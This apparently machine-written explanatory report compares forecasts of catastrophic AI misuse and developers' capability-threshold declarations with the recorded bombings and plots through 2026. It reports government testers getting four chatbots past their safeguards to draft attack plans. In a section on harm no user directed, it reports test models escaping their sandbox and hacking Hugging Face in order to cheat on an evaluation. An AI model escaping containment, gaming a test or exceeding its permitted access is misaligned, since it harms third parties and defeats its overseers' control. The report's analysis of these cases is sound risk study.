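# Why dangerous AI capabilities have not yet produced the catastrophic misuse that was feared

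## What is being compared when forecasts are set against misuse?

Since September 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety policies that set, in advance, the capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. The policies were motivated by a fear that a chatbot would help somebody make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. Developers have since declared that their models crossed several of these thresholds, but as of December 2026 no catastrophe of that kind is on the public record.

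That last claim rests on the judgement of a few people who follow the subject. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, ends with nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur, so Stephen Casper and his co-authors evidently knew of none so far. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, drew on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who described using AI models to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. Her article, which Homeland Security Newswire reprinted, still concludes that such cases "have not yet reached the catastrophic threshold of mass-casualty attacks". She means only the cases she discusses, and she also co-wrote the Belfer paper, so the two judgements are not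 independent.

The qualification comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. A Bulgarian news article of November 2026, *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове* ("US federal agents got help from the leading AI chatbots"), reports the GAO's remark that AI had reportedly helped in two real attacks, with the explosive device at a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 and with the planning of a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. A mass shooting causes mass casualties in the ordinary sense, but these sources do not report an attack in which AI help gave someone access to a far more destructive weapon, which is the event the thresholds were about.

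### Capability, threshold, uplift, misuse

A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could help cause severe harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with pathogens or breaking into computer networks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, so many impressive skills do not qualify. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing language models, states that dangerous capability does not measure realised harm, which also depends on where a company deploys the model, what the user intends and what filters are in place. Its definition of capability includes a model's resistance to manipulation. Keeping the two separate is clearer, because a company can change a filter without changing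 what the model knows.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance by a developer or a government, at which stronger protections become mandatory. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High, at which a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, at which it could open unprecedented ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its "critical capability levels" as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". That condition matters when comparing forecasts with events, because a company that declares a threshold crossed is describing what might happen without the protections it is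 supposed to apply.

The companies also measure from different starting points. In the versions that METR quotes, OpenAI's High level for biology applies if the model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google's threshold requires additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's applied if the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy a weapon, until Anthropic (2026) replaced that version of its policy in February 2026. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that, for hacking, the same model can meet OpenAI's High level and not yet trigger Google's, because OpenAI's wording concerns what the model can do and Google's concerns the resulting harm. News that a model has crossed a threshold is therefore weaker than it sounds,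 and its meaning varies by company.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools at hand, such as web search, so it depends on both the model and the person. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but still struggle to carry out the physical work, that organised groups can pool skills and turn the same information into working operations, and that states gain relatively less because they are already highly capable. Some writers use the word more broadly. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), uplift means the difference an AI assistant makes to annual risk after accounting for its safeguards. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from assuming that a model that greatly improves a person's performance also greatly increases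 annual risk.

*Misuse* is harm, or attempted harm, by a person who deliberately uses an AI system to cause it. Foiled plots count, and so does the use of stolen models, which Google DeepMind (2025) includes in its definition of misuse risk.

A *catastrophic incident* is an event with mass casualties or comparable damage, but the threshold varies between documents. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, set it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework puts severe economic harm at around $100 billion. Some forecasting studies count only events with at least 100,000 deaths, so an attack could easily meet the legal threshold and still not count in those studies.

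### Why a threshold and a misuse record measure different things

A threshold describes a model, while a misuse record lists what people did or tried to do with the materials they could get, against defended targets. Most of the difference between the two has little to do with the model. For example, the CSIS guide notes that a model can write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts it, help design an experiment without supplying the biological materials, and explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge.

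Risk researchers have complained for some time that company policies set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk, and never for the risk itself (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capabilities an "imperfect proxy for risk" but says companies use them because evaluating a model is easier than estimating how much harm malicious people will do with it. That seems a fair defence of the practice, but nobody can work out from a capability threshold how many attacks to expect.

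The same caution applies to demonstrations. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that in spring 2026 GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and got four leading chatbots to produce plans for terrorist attacks, each in under 12 hours. This was a test, not misuse, and it showed that a determined user could get past those products' safeguards at that time. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director in charge, remarked that the AI cannot go to the store for you, and the test did not measure how many people want such a plan or could carry one out.

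### From capability to harm

The steps in between can be written as a multiplication:

**extra events per year = people who intend the harm × share who turn to AI × share who get useful help despite safeguards × rise in their chance of success**

The formula comes from comparing the expected number of harmful events with and without AI. If N people intend some harm in a given year and each has a chance p₀ of success without AI, the expected number of events is N × p₀. If n of them get useful help from AI that raises their chance to p₁, and the rest are unaffected, the expected number becomes n × p₁ + (N − n) × p₀. The increase is n × (p₁ − p₀). The first three factors of the formula multiply to n, and the fourth is p₁ − p₀.

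**Every number in this example is invented.** In some year, 100 people intend a particular kind of attack. Half of them turn to an AI model, and 20 of those 50 (40%) get useful help despite the safeguards. The help raises each recipient's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%.

100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.5% − 0.1%) = 0.08 extra events a year

That is one extra attack every 12.5 years. Without AI, the same 100 people would have produced 0.1 attacks a year, or one a decade. With AI, the total is 0.18 a year, or roughly one every five and a half years. Each helped person's chance rose fivefold, but the total rose only 1.8-fold. At either rate, a few years without an attack would be unsurprising.

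The formula also shows that capability and harm need not move together. If a better model raises the 20 people's chance to 0.9%, the extra events double to 0.16 a year. If the developer also halves the share who get past the safeguards, the figure falls back to 0.08, so expected harm is unchanged even though the model is more dangerous. Harm can also rise without the model becoming more dangerous. Anterola and colleagues multiply harm by an exposure factor that depends on how a developer releases a model. They set it at 1 for ordinary public access and below 1 for restricted access, and allow it to exceed 1 for open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

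Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a serious model along the same lines for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He estimated that if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helped plan the attack, with no further safeguards, the number of people able to engineer such a virus without being stopped would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

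These figures depend heavily on judgement, and Righetti's 90% range for the higher one runs from 0.15% to 13%. Almost none of the people newly able to start an epidemic want to, so even at 1.0% a year one would expect such an event about once a century. The expected annual toll still rises by 12,000 deaths, because a single epidemic might kill millions. A forecaster can therefore believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous and still expect no such epidemic this year or next.

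### Where the simple chain breaks down

The multiplication treats the number of people with intent as fixed, which it may not be. Righetti assumes that the share of able science graduates who would try doubles once AI help is available. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the underlying disagreement. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, notes that most people do not want to commit terrorism and that those who do rarely have the skill and resources for a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a powerful model gives skill to people who have only the malice, and he thinks there may be many of them. Both can be right about the past, but they differ on how many would-be attackers have been held back only by incompetence, and testing a model cannot settle that.

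Averages across attackers are also misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of success for ten people with laboratory experience from 2% to 3%. If they seek and get help at the same rates as before, they would cause 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1% = 0.02 extra events a year. Their chance of success rises only 1.5-fold, but each of them adds 2.5 times as much risk as each of the original hundred. An evaluation with only novice participants would not measure this added risk.

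The formula leaves out severity and repeated attempts by the same attacker. Both matter most for hacking, where a criminal group may strike hundreds of targets and a better tool may let it attack larger ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore use four factors: attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per success. They applied these to nine attack scenarios, using estimates from experts and from language models playing experts. No single factor explained most of the increase in risk. They advise against relying on the exact numbers, which is sensible because their human experts disagreed most about the numbers of attackers and attempts, which capability tests do not measure. For terrorism, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls it a realistic possibility that AI-aided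 coordination could raise attempts, success and severity together, but also calls this the most uncertain pathway it considers.

The number of attempts also affects how soon anyone would notice a change. The FBI's internet crime centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024. A modest rise in that number could show up in the statistics within a year or two, if people counted properly, while the same proportional rise in biological attacks could go unnoticed for decades.

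### Harm that no malicious user directed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, they did this to get information that would help them cheat on the test. The intrusion was real, but it was not misuse, because nobody with malicious intent had told the models to do it. It would have been misuse if a criminal gang had directed the same agents to attack the company.

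The distinction matters because the two problems have different causes. The chain above begins with people who intend harm, and the Hugging Face case involved none. The risk there depended on how many agents OpenAI was running, what it had trained them to pursue and how well it had contained them. Account bans and refusals aimed at malicious users don't address any of these factors. Amodei took the incident as a warning of worse. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Amodei thinks a more capable group of such agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe caused by AI, but it would not show whether forecasts of misuse were right.

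The incident is evidence about capability, although it isn't a case of misuse. If agents can do something without being told to, a person with access to them might be able to order them to do it, so the incident bears on the last factor in the chain.

### Which harms the comparison covers

This report compares forecasts with misuse in full for physical attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. It covers fraud, propaganda and surveillance only briefly. Although these make up a large part of actual misuse and do steady damage, the thresholds were mostly not meant for them. METR found that company policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some covered large-scale manipulation, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025.

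METR's list of common threats also omits bombs and guns, but they belong in the comparison because attackers who consulted chatbots have mostly used these weapons.

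## What was predicted, and which thresholds have been crossed?

People who warned about AI misuse made three kinds of prediction. Some predicted when models would gain dangerous capabilities. Others estimated how much those capabilities would raise the risk of an attack. A few gave odds that attacks or epidemics would happen. Only this last kind can be compared directly with the record of misuse, and the odds were mostly low.

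### When the capability would arrive

The best-known dated prediction comes from *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether language models could supply the harder steps in making a biological weapon, which search engines and textbooks do not cover. Anthropic found that the models of the day could supply some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei wrote that there was a substantial risk that in two to three years, without appropriate guardrails, models would fill in all the missing pieces. This could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

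Amodei's prediction was more conditional than its reputation suggests. It covered July 2025 to July 2026, and he did not quantify the "substantial risk". He described a world without guardrails, although his company had already trained its models to refuse requests for help with an attack and built systems to catch users who made such requests. He expected more people to become able to carry out an attack, but did not estimate how many would want to.

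To arrive at the date, Amodei treated the power of an AI system as roughly the product of three things: how many chips the developer trains it on, how fast the chips are, and how effective the training algorithms are. By his figures, the number of chips was growing by two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, those rates give growth of about sixfold to twentyfold a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years. This is a decent argument that models would get much better at something, but it doesn't establish that they would get better at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. His evidence for that was Anthropic's own study, which he described to the senators only in outline.

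Reports of Amodei's warning left out its conditions. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his spoken version, in which AI would fill in the missing pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", but the quoted sentence doesn't mention guardrails. Fox News reported that AI could be just a few years away from giving bad actors the capacity for such attacks. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reports that Amodei fears people could use AI to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". None of these misreports him badly, but someone who saw only the IBJ article could reasonably have expected an attack by the summer of 2025, which Amodei had not predicted.

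Later forecasts of this kind were more specific. One, posted on an online forum after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, distinguished between helping experts and helping novices, and between known and novel weapons. Its author thought that models could already help experts acquire and use known biological weapons, and gave late 2025 as the median date for models being able to help novices do so. The author expected models to be able to help experts develop novel weapons in late 2026, and novices in early 2028. These dates are only for what models can do, and the author was still working on a separate forecast of how often AI would cause a biological catastrophe.

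### How much the risk would rise

The largest survey on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

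Each forecaster estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, once without conditions and again for 13 scenarios, in each of which language models had shown a particular capability. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the questions in their own specialties.

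The median expert put the unconditional risk at 0.3% a year and raised it fivefold, to 1.5%, for the virology scenario. The median superforecaster raised it less, from 0.38% to 0.7%. The two groups therefore differed on this scenario, although the institute's summary describes their results as similar. Both gave their highest estimates for a combination of capabilities, in which models helped one in ten non-experts to synthesise influenza, wrote plausible attack plans and helped people obtain the DNA. The medians there were 2.3% for experts and 3% for superforecasters. The superforecasters seem to have cared less about a model's test score than about whether beginners succeeded with its help.

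The 0.3% was the experts' overall estimate for 2028, including the effect of whatever AI progress they expected by then, so it isn't the risk without AI. It may also include accidental releases from laboratories, which Parry, Williams and colleagues counted as human-caused in a later survey with nearly the same question, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. So neither 0.3% nor 1.5% is an estimate of how often people will misuse AI.

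Most of the experts expected the capabilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Most participants also thought that no model would match the virologists until after 2030. But SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the best team in April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The institute thought models had probably also met a second of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

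TIME, which was first to report the study, ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely". The experts had put the risk at 1.5% if a model passed the test, and a model had passed it, so TIME concluded that the risk was now 1.5%.

This doesn't quite follow. Imagine one forecaster who holds all of the median expert's views. Her overall estimate has to be an average of her estimates for a world with the capability and a world without it, weighted by how likely she thinks each world is:

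**0.3% = P(capability) × 1.5% + P(no capability) × risk without the capability**

The risk without the capability cannot be negative, so P(capability) can be at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. (Medians from a group need not obey this rule exactly, but the result fits what the experts said about dates.) She therefore thought the scenario unlikely. To imagine it, she had to assume that AI in general had advanced much faster than she expected, and that models were presumably good at many other dangerous things too.

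When she learns that a model has passed, she might decide that the risk really is 1.5%, or that the test was easier than it looked and passing it is a weaker sign of danger than she had assumed. Her earlier answers don't show which she would decide. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their risk estimates had risen as they said they would.

Some indirect evidence suggests that forecasters did not take the fivefold rise at face value. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, starting after August 2025, when o3's result had been public for months. They asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after respondents learned that a laboratory trial had found less benefit from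 chatbots than they expected. The sample was different, so this doesn't prove that anybody changed their mind, but a group that believed the risk had just risen fivefold would be unlikely to give that answer.

Estimates in the same survey also varied widely around the median. A quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference that is much larger than the fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. Righetti's model of a lone attacker gives a result in the same direction as the 2025 study, but the two are not fully independent, since Righetti thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for helping to run his survey of forecasters.

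### What the experts expected safeguards to do

The part of the 2025 study most useful for explaining the uneventful record is about prevention. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The institute then asked how that risk would change if two sets of measures were both in place. In the first, AI companies would keep their most capable models closed, so that nobody could download them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its refusals. In the second, major economies would require companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order to screen their customers and orders.

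With both measures in place, the median estimate fell to 0.4%, reversing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability had added, or about nine-tenths.

The 0.4% comes from the influenza scenario. TIME's article goes from the 1.5% for the virology test to the 0.4% without mentioning that the scenario has changed, so a reader could easily conclude that the experts had judged how well safeguards would contain the capability o3 had just shown. The experts may well believe that safeguards would contain it, but they were answering a different question when they gave the 0.4%.

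The estimate also assumes measures that governments and companies have only partly adopted. In July 2025, TIME reported that no law required synthesis companies to screen the sequences they receive. By November 2026, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire, the US government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. The scenario assumed more than one country's rules. It also required frontier models to be closed, while developers continue to publish open-weight models.

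So the 0.4% doesn't describe the world of 2026, but it does show that the experts thought companies could stop most of the extra risk at two points, when a model answers a request and when someone orders DNA. Even that finding calls for some caution, because respondents were imagining laws and safeguards that work as intended.

### Did anyone predict a wave of catastrophes?

Some relevant forecasts are older than ChatGPT. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 14 specialists in biological risk. Its questions included whether non-state actors such as terrorists would kill at least 1,000 people, or at least 100,000, with a biological weapon. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally gave lower odds of biological catastrophe than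 the specialists did.

Most participants started from the past success rate of such attacks, and terrorists had never succeeded at this scale. They expected technology to give more people access to dangerous pathogens, but many doubted that attackers would choose a weapon that is hard to aim when they had so many others. Williams notes that the organisers recruited some of the experts through groups concerned with existential risk, so the panel was probably more worried than the profession as a whole.

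*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's long-range forecasts into annual odds. The odds of a genetically engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, are 0.04% a year based on the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.18% based on the experts'. The experts' figure rises to 0.58% for a future period of greater danger. Smaller attacks would be more likely, but these odds give little reason to expect a wave of them.

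The closest thing to a forecast of catastrophes came much later, in June 2026, when the University of Queensland (2026) reported on a survey of experts. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks to be more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

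The survey's 18 risks surely overlap, so its answers imply a lower chance of something terrible happening than they seem to. If the risks were so closely linked that either all of them happened or none did, the same answers would imply only a 10% chance. Some of the risks, such as competitive pressure between developers and failures of governance, are not misuse. The forecasts also run to 2031, so a quiet 2026 is little evidence against them, and they are conditional on nobody doing anything about the risks, which is already false.

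Other forecasts concern far larger disasters over far longer periods. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. If AI capabilities advance rapidly, experts attribute roughly two-thirds of this century's risk of such an event to AI. Some respondents expected smaller "warning events" to come first and prompt governments to take protective measures. This is perhaps the closest the institute's forecasters came to predicting a run of lesser catastrophes, but they gave no near date for it. Amodei's 2026 warning does give a near date, but it concerns runaway agents rather than misuse.

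The expectation of a wave therefore seems to have been mostly an inference by readers who heard that models would soon be able to help make a weapon, and that this would multiply the risk by five, but forgot that the risk started at 0.3% a year. Even at 1.5% a year, an uneventful year is by far the most likely outcome.

The wording of the warnings made it easy to read them as predictions of frequent disasters. Amodei wrote of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security over the next 2 to 3 years" and of misuse "on a grand scale". Few people listening to a Senate hearing would take that to mean a risk of one or two percent. The language is defensible, because even a small chance of a million deaths is a grave threat. But it gave the public no way to tell whether the disasters were expected to be rare or frequent.

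### Which thresholds have developers declared crossed?

While forecasters were giving odds for 2028, developers were making declarations about models they were about to release. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4. Its policy then required these protections for any model past its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was past that threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had done for every previous model.

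OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 by treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. In GPT-5's system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is the company's definition of High. It called the decision precautionary. In February 2026, it treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

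In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026), OpenAI was still cautious, saying that it was "treating" three new models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. It was firmer that the two stronger models fell short of Critical, the next level up. OpenAI reported that they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets.

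Eight weeks later, on September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model "meets our Critical threshold" in cybersecurity, without the qualifier "cannot rule out". OpenAI explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even in many well-defended systems.

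By September 2026, Anthropic had replaced its old levels. That month it placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1, its level for known chemical and biological weapons, rather than CB-2, its level for novel ones.

The newest declaration is in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it "determined" that both models meet its Critical threshold in cybersecurity and its High threshold in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems, but that threshold bears only indirectly on misuse.

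| Date | Developer and model | Level | How the developer put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections | Precaution: could not clearly rule the danger out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution: no "definitive evidence" |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Precaution |
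| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | High, cybersecurity and biology | "Treating" the models as High; finding that they fell short of Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Finding |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | Placed at CB-1, below CB-2 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical, cybersecurity; High, biology and chemistry | Finding |
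| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High, AI self-improvement | Finding |

### What a precautionary crossing means

A developer that declares a precautionary crossing is reporting that its tests can no longer show the model to be safe. It has not shown that the model is dangerous, and the probability that the model is past the threshold could be quite low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stronger protections cause a developer a loss of 1 unit through engineering work and annoyed customers, and would prevent a loss of 50 units if the model were dangerous. The protections are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%, so a sensible company would switch them on long before it believed the model had probably reached the threshold.

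The declarations of 2025 are poor evidence that any forecast had come true. Amodei was talking about models that could fill in *all* the missing pieces. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, the first month of the period Amodei's forecast covered, but it had no definitive evidence that the model could give even meaningful help.

The declarations do not meet the conditions in the 2025 forecasting study either. Its scenarios were defined by test results or success rates, and an epidemic had to kill more than 100,000 people to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold for severe harm at the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

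The later findings are stronger evidence, although they are also partly precautionary. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations only. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. The 15-point difference came from the change in refusals.

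OpenAI treats a score of 80% on this test as an indication of High capability, and Rosalind fell just short. The company then counted every refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that safety training may hide what a model knows, and this raised the score to 85.0%. With that adjustment, the model passed the High mark in three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the classification. The adjustment is defensible because anyone who gets past the refusals gets the knowledge behind them. But 85.0% is an upper limit, since the model might not have answered every refused question correctly.

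OpenAI's move from "treating" models as High in biology to determining that they are High also doesn't seem to reflect a sudden jump in capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the new model as highly capable but reports mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". OpenAI also invited two leading pandemic scientists to test whether a version without safeguards would come up with sensitive ideas about existing and new biological threats. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their conclusion that the model struggles to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios. This small pilot used minimal prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. It doesn't settle whether the model could help an expert develop a novel weapon, a capability the forum forecast predicted by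 late 2026. thezvi doubts that the GPT-6.2 models should be designated Critical in biology but isn't confident of this.

The evidence for the cybersecurity finding is more concrete. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal test on flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra two and a half months earlier. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, a security firm, the new model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission.

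No model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI still tightened its default limits on high-risk security requests, and acknowledged that this makes both new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

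## What did chatbots contribute to bombings, shootings and foiled plots?

Most attackers who consulted chatbots didn't need models as capable as these. Two men who set off bombs in the United States in 2025 had both asked a chatbot about conventional explosives by January of that year, months before any of the declarations in the table above. Police and journalists have since documented more cases, but we can't tell how much AI helped an attacker just from knowing that they used it.

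*Counterfactual contribution* means the part of an attack that would not have happened, or would have gone worse for the attacker, without the AI system. Nobody can observe it, since each attack happened only once, but the evidence in a case can put limits on it. A chatbot did not supply skills or materials that the attacker already had. Advice that the attacker never used did not add to the damage. And if the attacker could have got the same answer from an accomplice or a video, losing the chatbot would have done little more than slow the attacker down.

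### Las Vegas, January 2025

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, an instant before the truck exploded. According to the Associated Press's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), the explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel.

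Livelsberger had questioned ChatGPT on December 27, the day before he rented the truck. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police: Cybertruck driver used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas explosion* (2025) reports that he asked about the legal limits on buying exploding rifle targets and about how to set them off. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* adds that he looked into how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself.

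Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this use of AI a "game changer". He knew of no earlier incident on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already publicly available online, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (Atkinson, 2025) found experts divided on whether ChatGPT's role should raise concern.

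OpenAI stood to benefit from this answer, but most of the evidence supports it. Livelsberger had deployed twice to Afghanistan. Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues (2025) report that an official of the ATF, the federal agency that investigates explosions, thought the device was less sophisticated than expected from someone with his military experience. Whatever ChatGPT told him did not make him more capable than he already was.

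Livelsberger bought the exploding targets he had asked ChatGPT about, but they may have added nothing to the explosion. Kenny Cooper of the ATF told the press that the blast came from fuel and was weaker than a detonation of the high explosives would have been. Cooper could not say whether Livelsberger had decided against setting them off or had tried and failed. Investigators had not established what ignited the fuel, though they thought it could have been the muzzle flash of his gun.

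The small toll is weaker evidence than it looks, because Livelsberger wrote that he had no intention of killing anyone but himself. Someone who wanted to kill many people might have done more harm with the same answers. OpenAI's reply also doesn't address convenience, since public information can still take hours to find. But Livelsberger had five days, and a few more hours of searching would probably not have stopped him.

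The public may never learn much more about the case. Fox News, citing a later police document, reports that the Department of War declared his manifesto classified and that the federal government took over the investigation.

### Palm Springs, May 2025

The second bombing did far more damage. On May 17, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and gutted the building. Officials called it possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025).

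In the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025), federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's belief that people should not be born, shipped him a large amount of an explosive precursor and then stayed with him for two weeks from January 25. Three days before Park arrived, Bartkus used an AI chat application, which prosecutors did not name, to research how to make powerful explosions with that chemical. The two men then spent time in a garage "running experiments".

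Park and Bartkus had much of what they needed before they used a chatbot. Park allegedly began buying the chemical in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investigators found handwritten formulas for explosives in his home, and the FBI compared one of them to the bomb used in Oklahoma City in 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs bombing investigation turns to the explosives* (2025) reports that Bartkus was a rocket hobbyist. ABC News found an archive of videos, apparently his, that goes back at least six years. Several of the videos seem to show tests of homemade devices.

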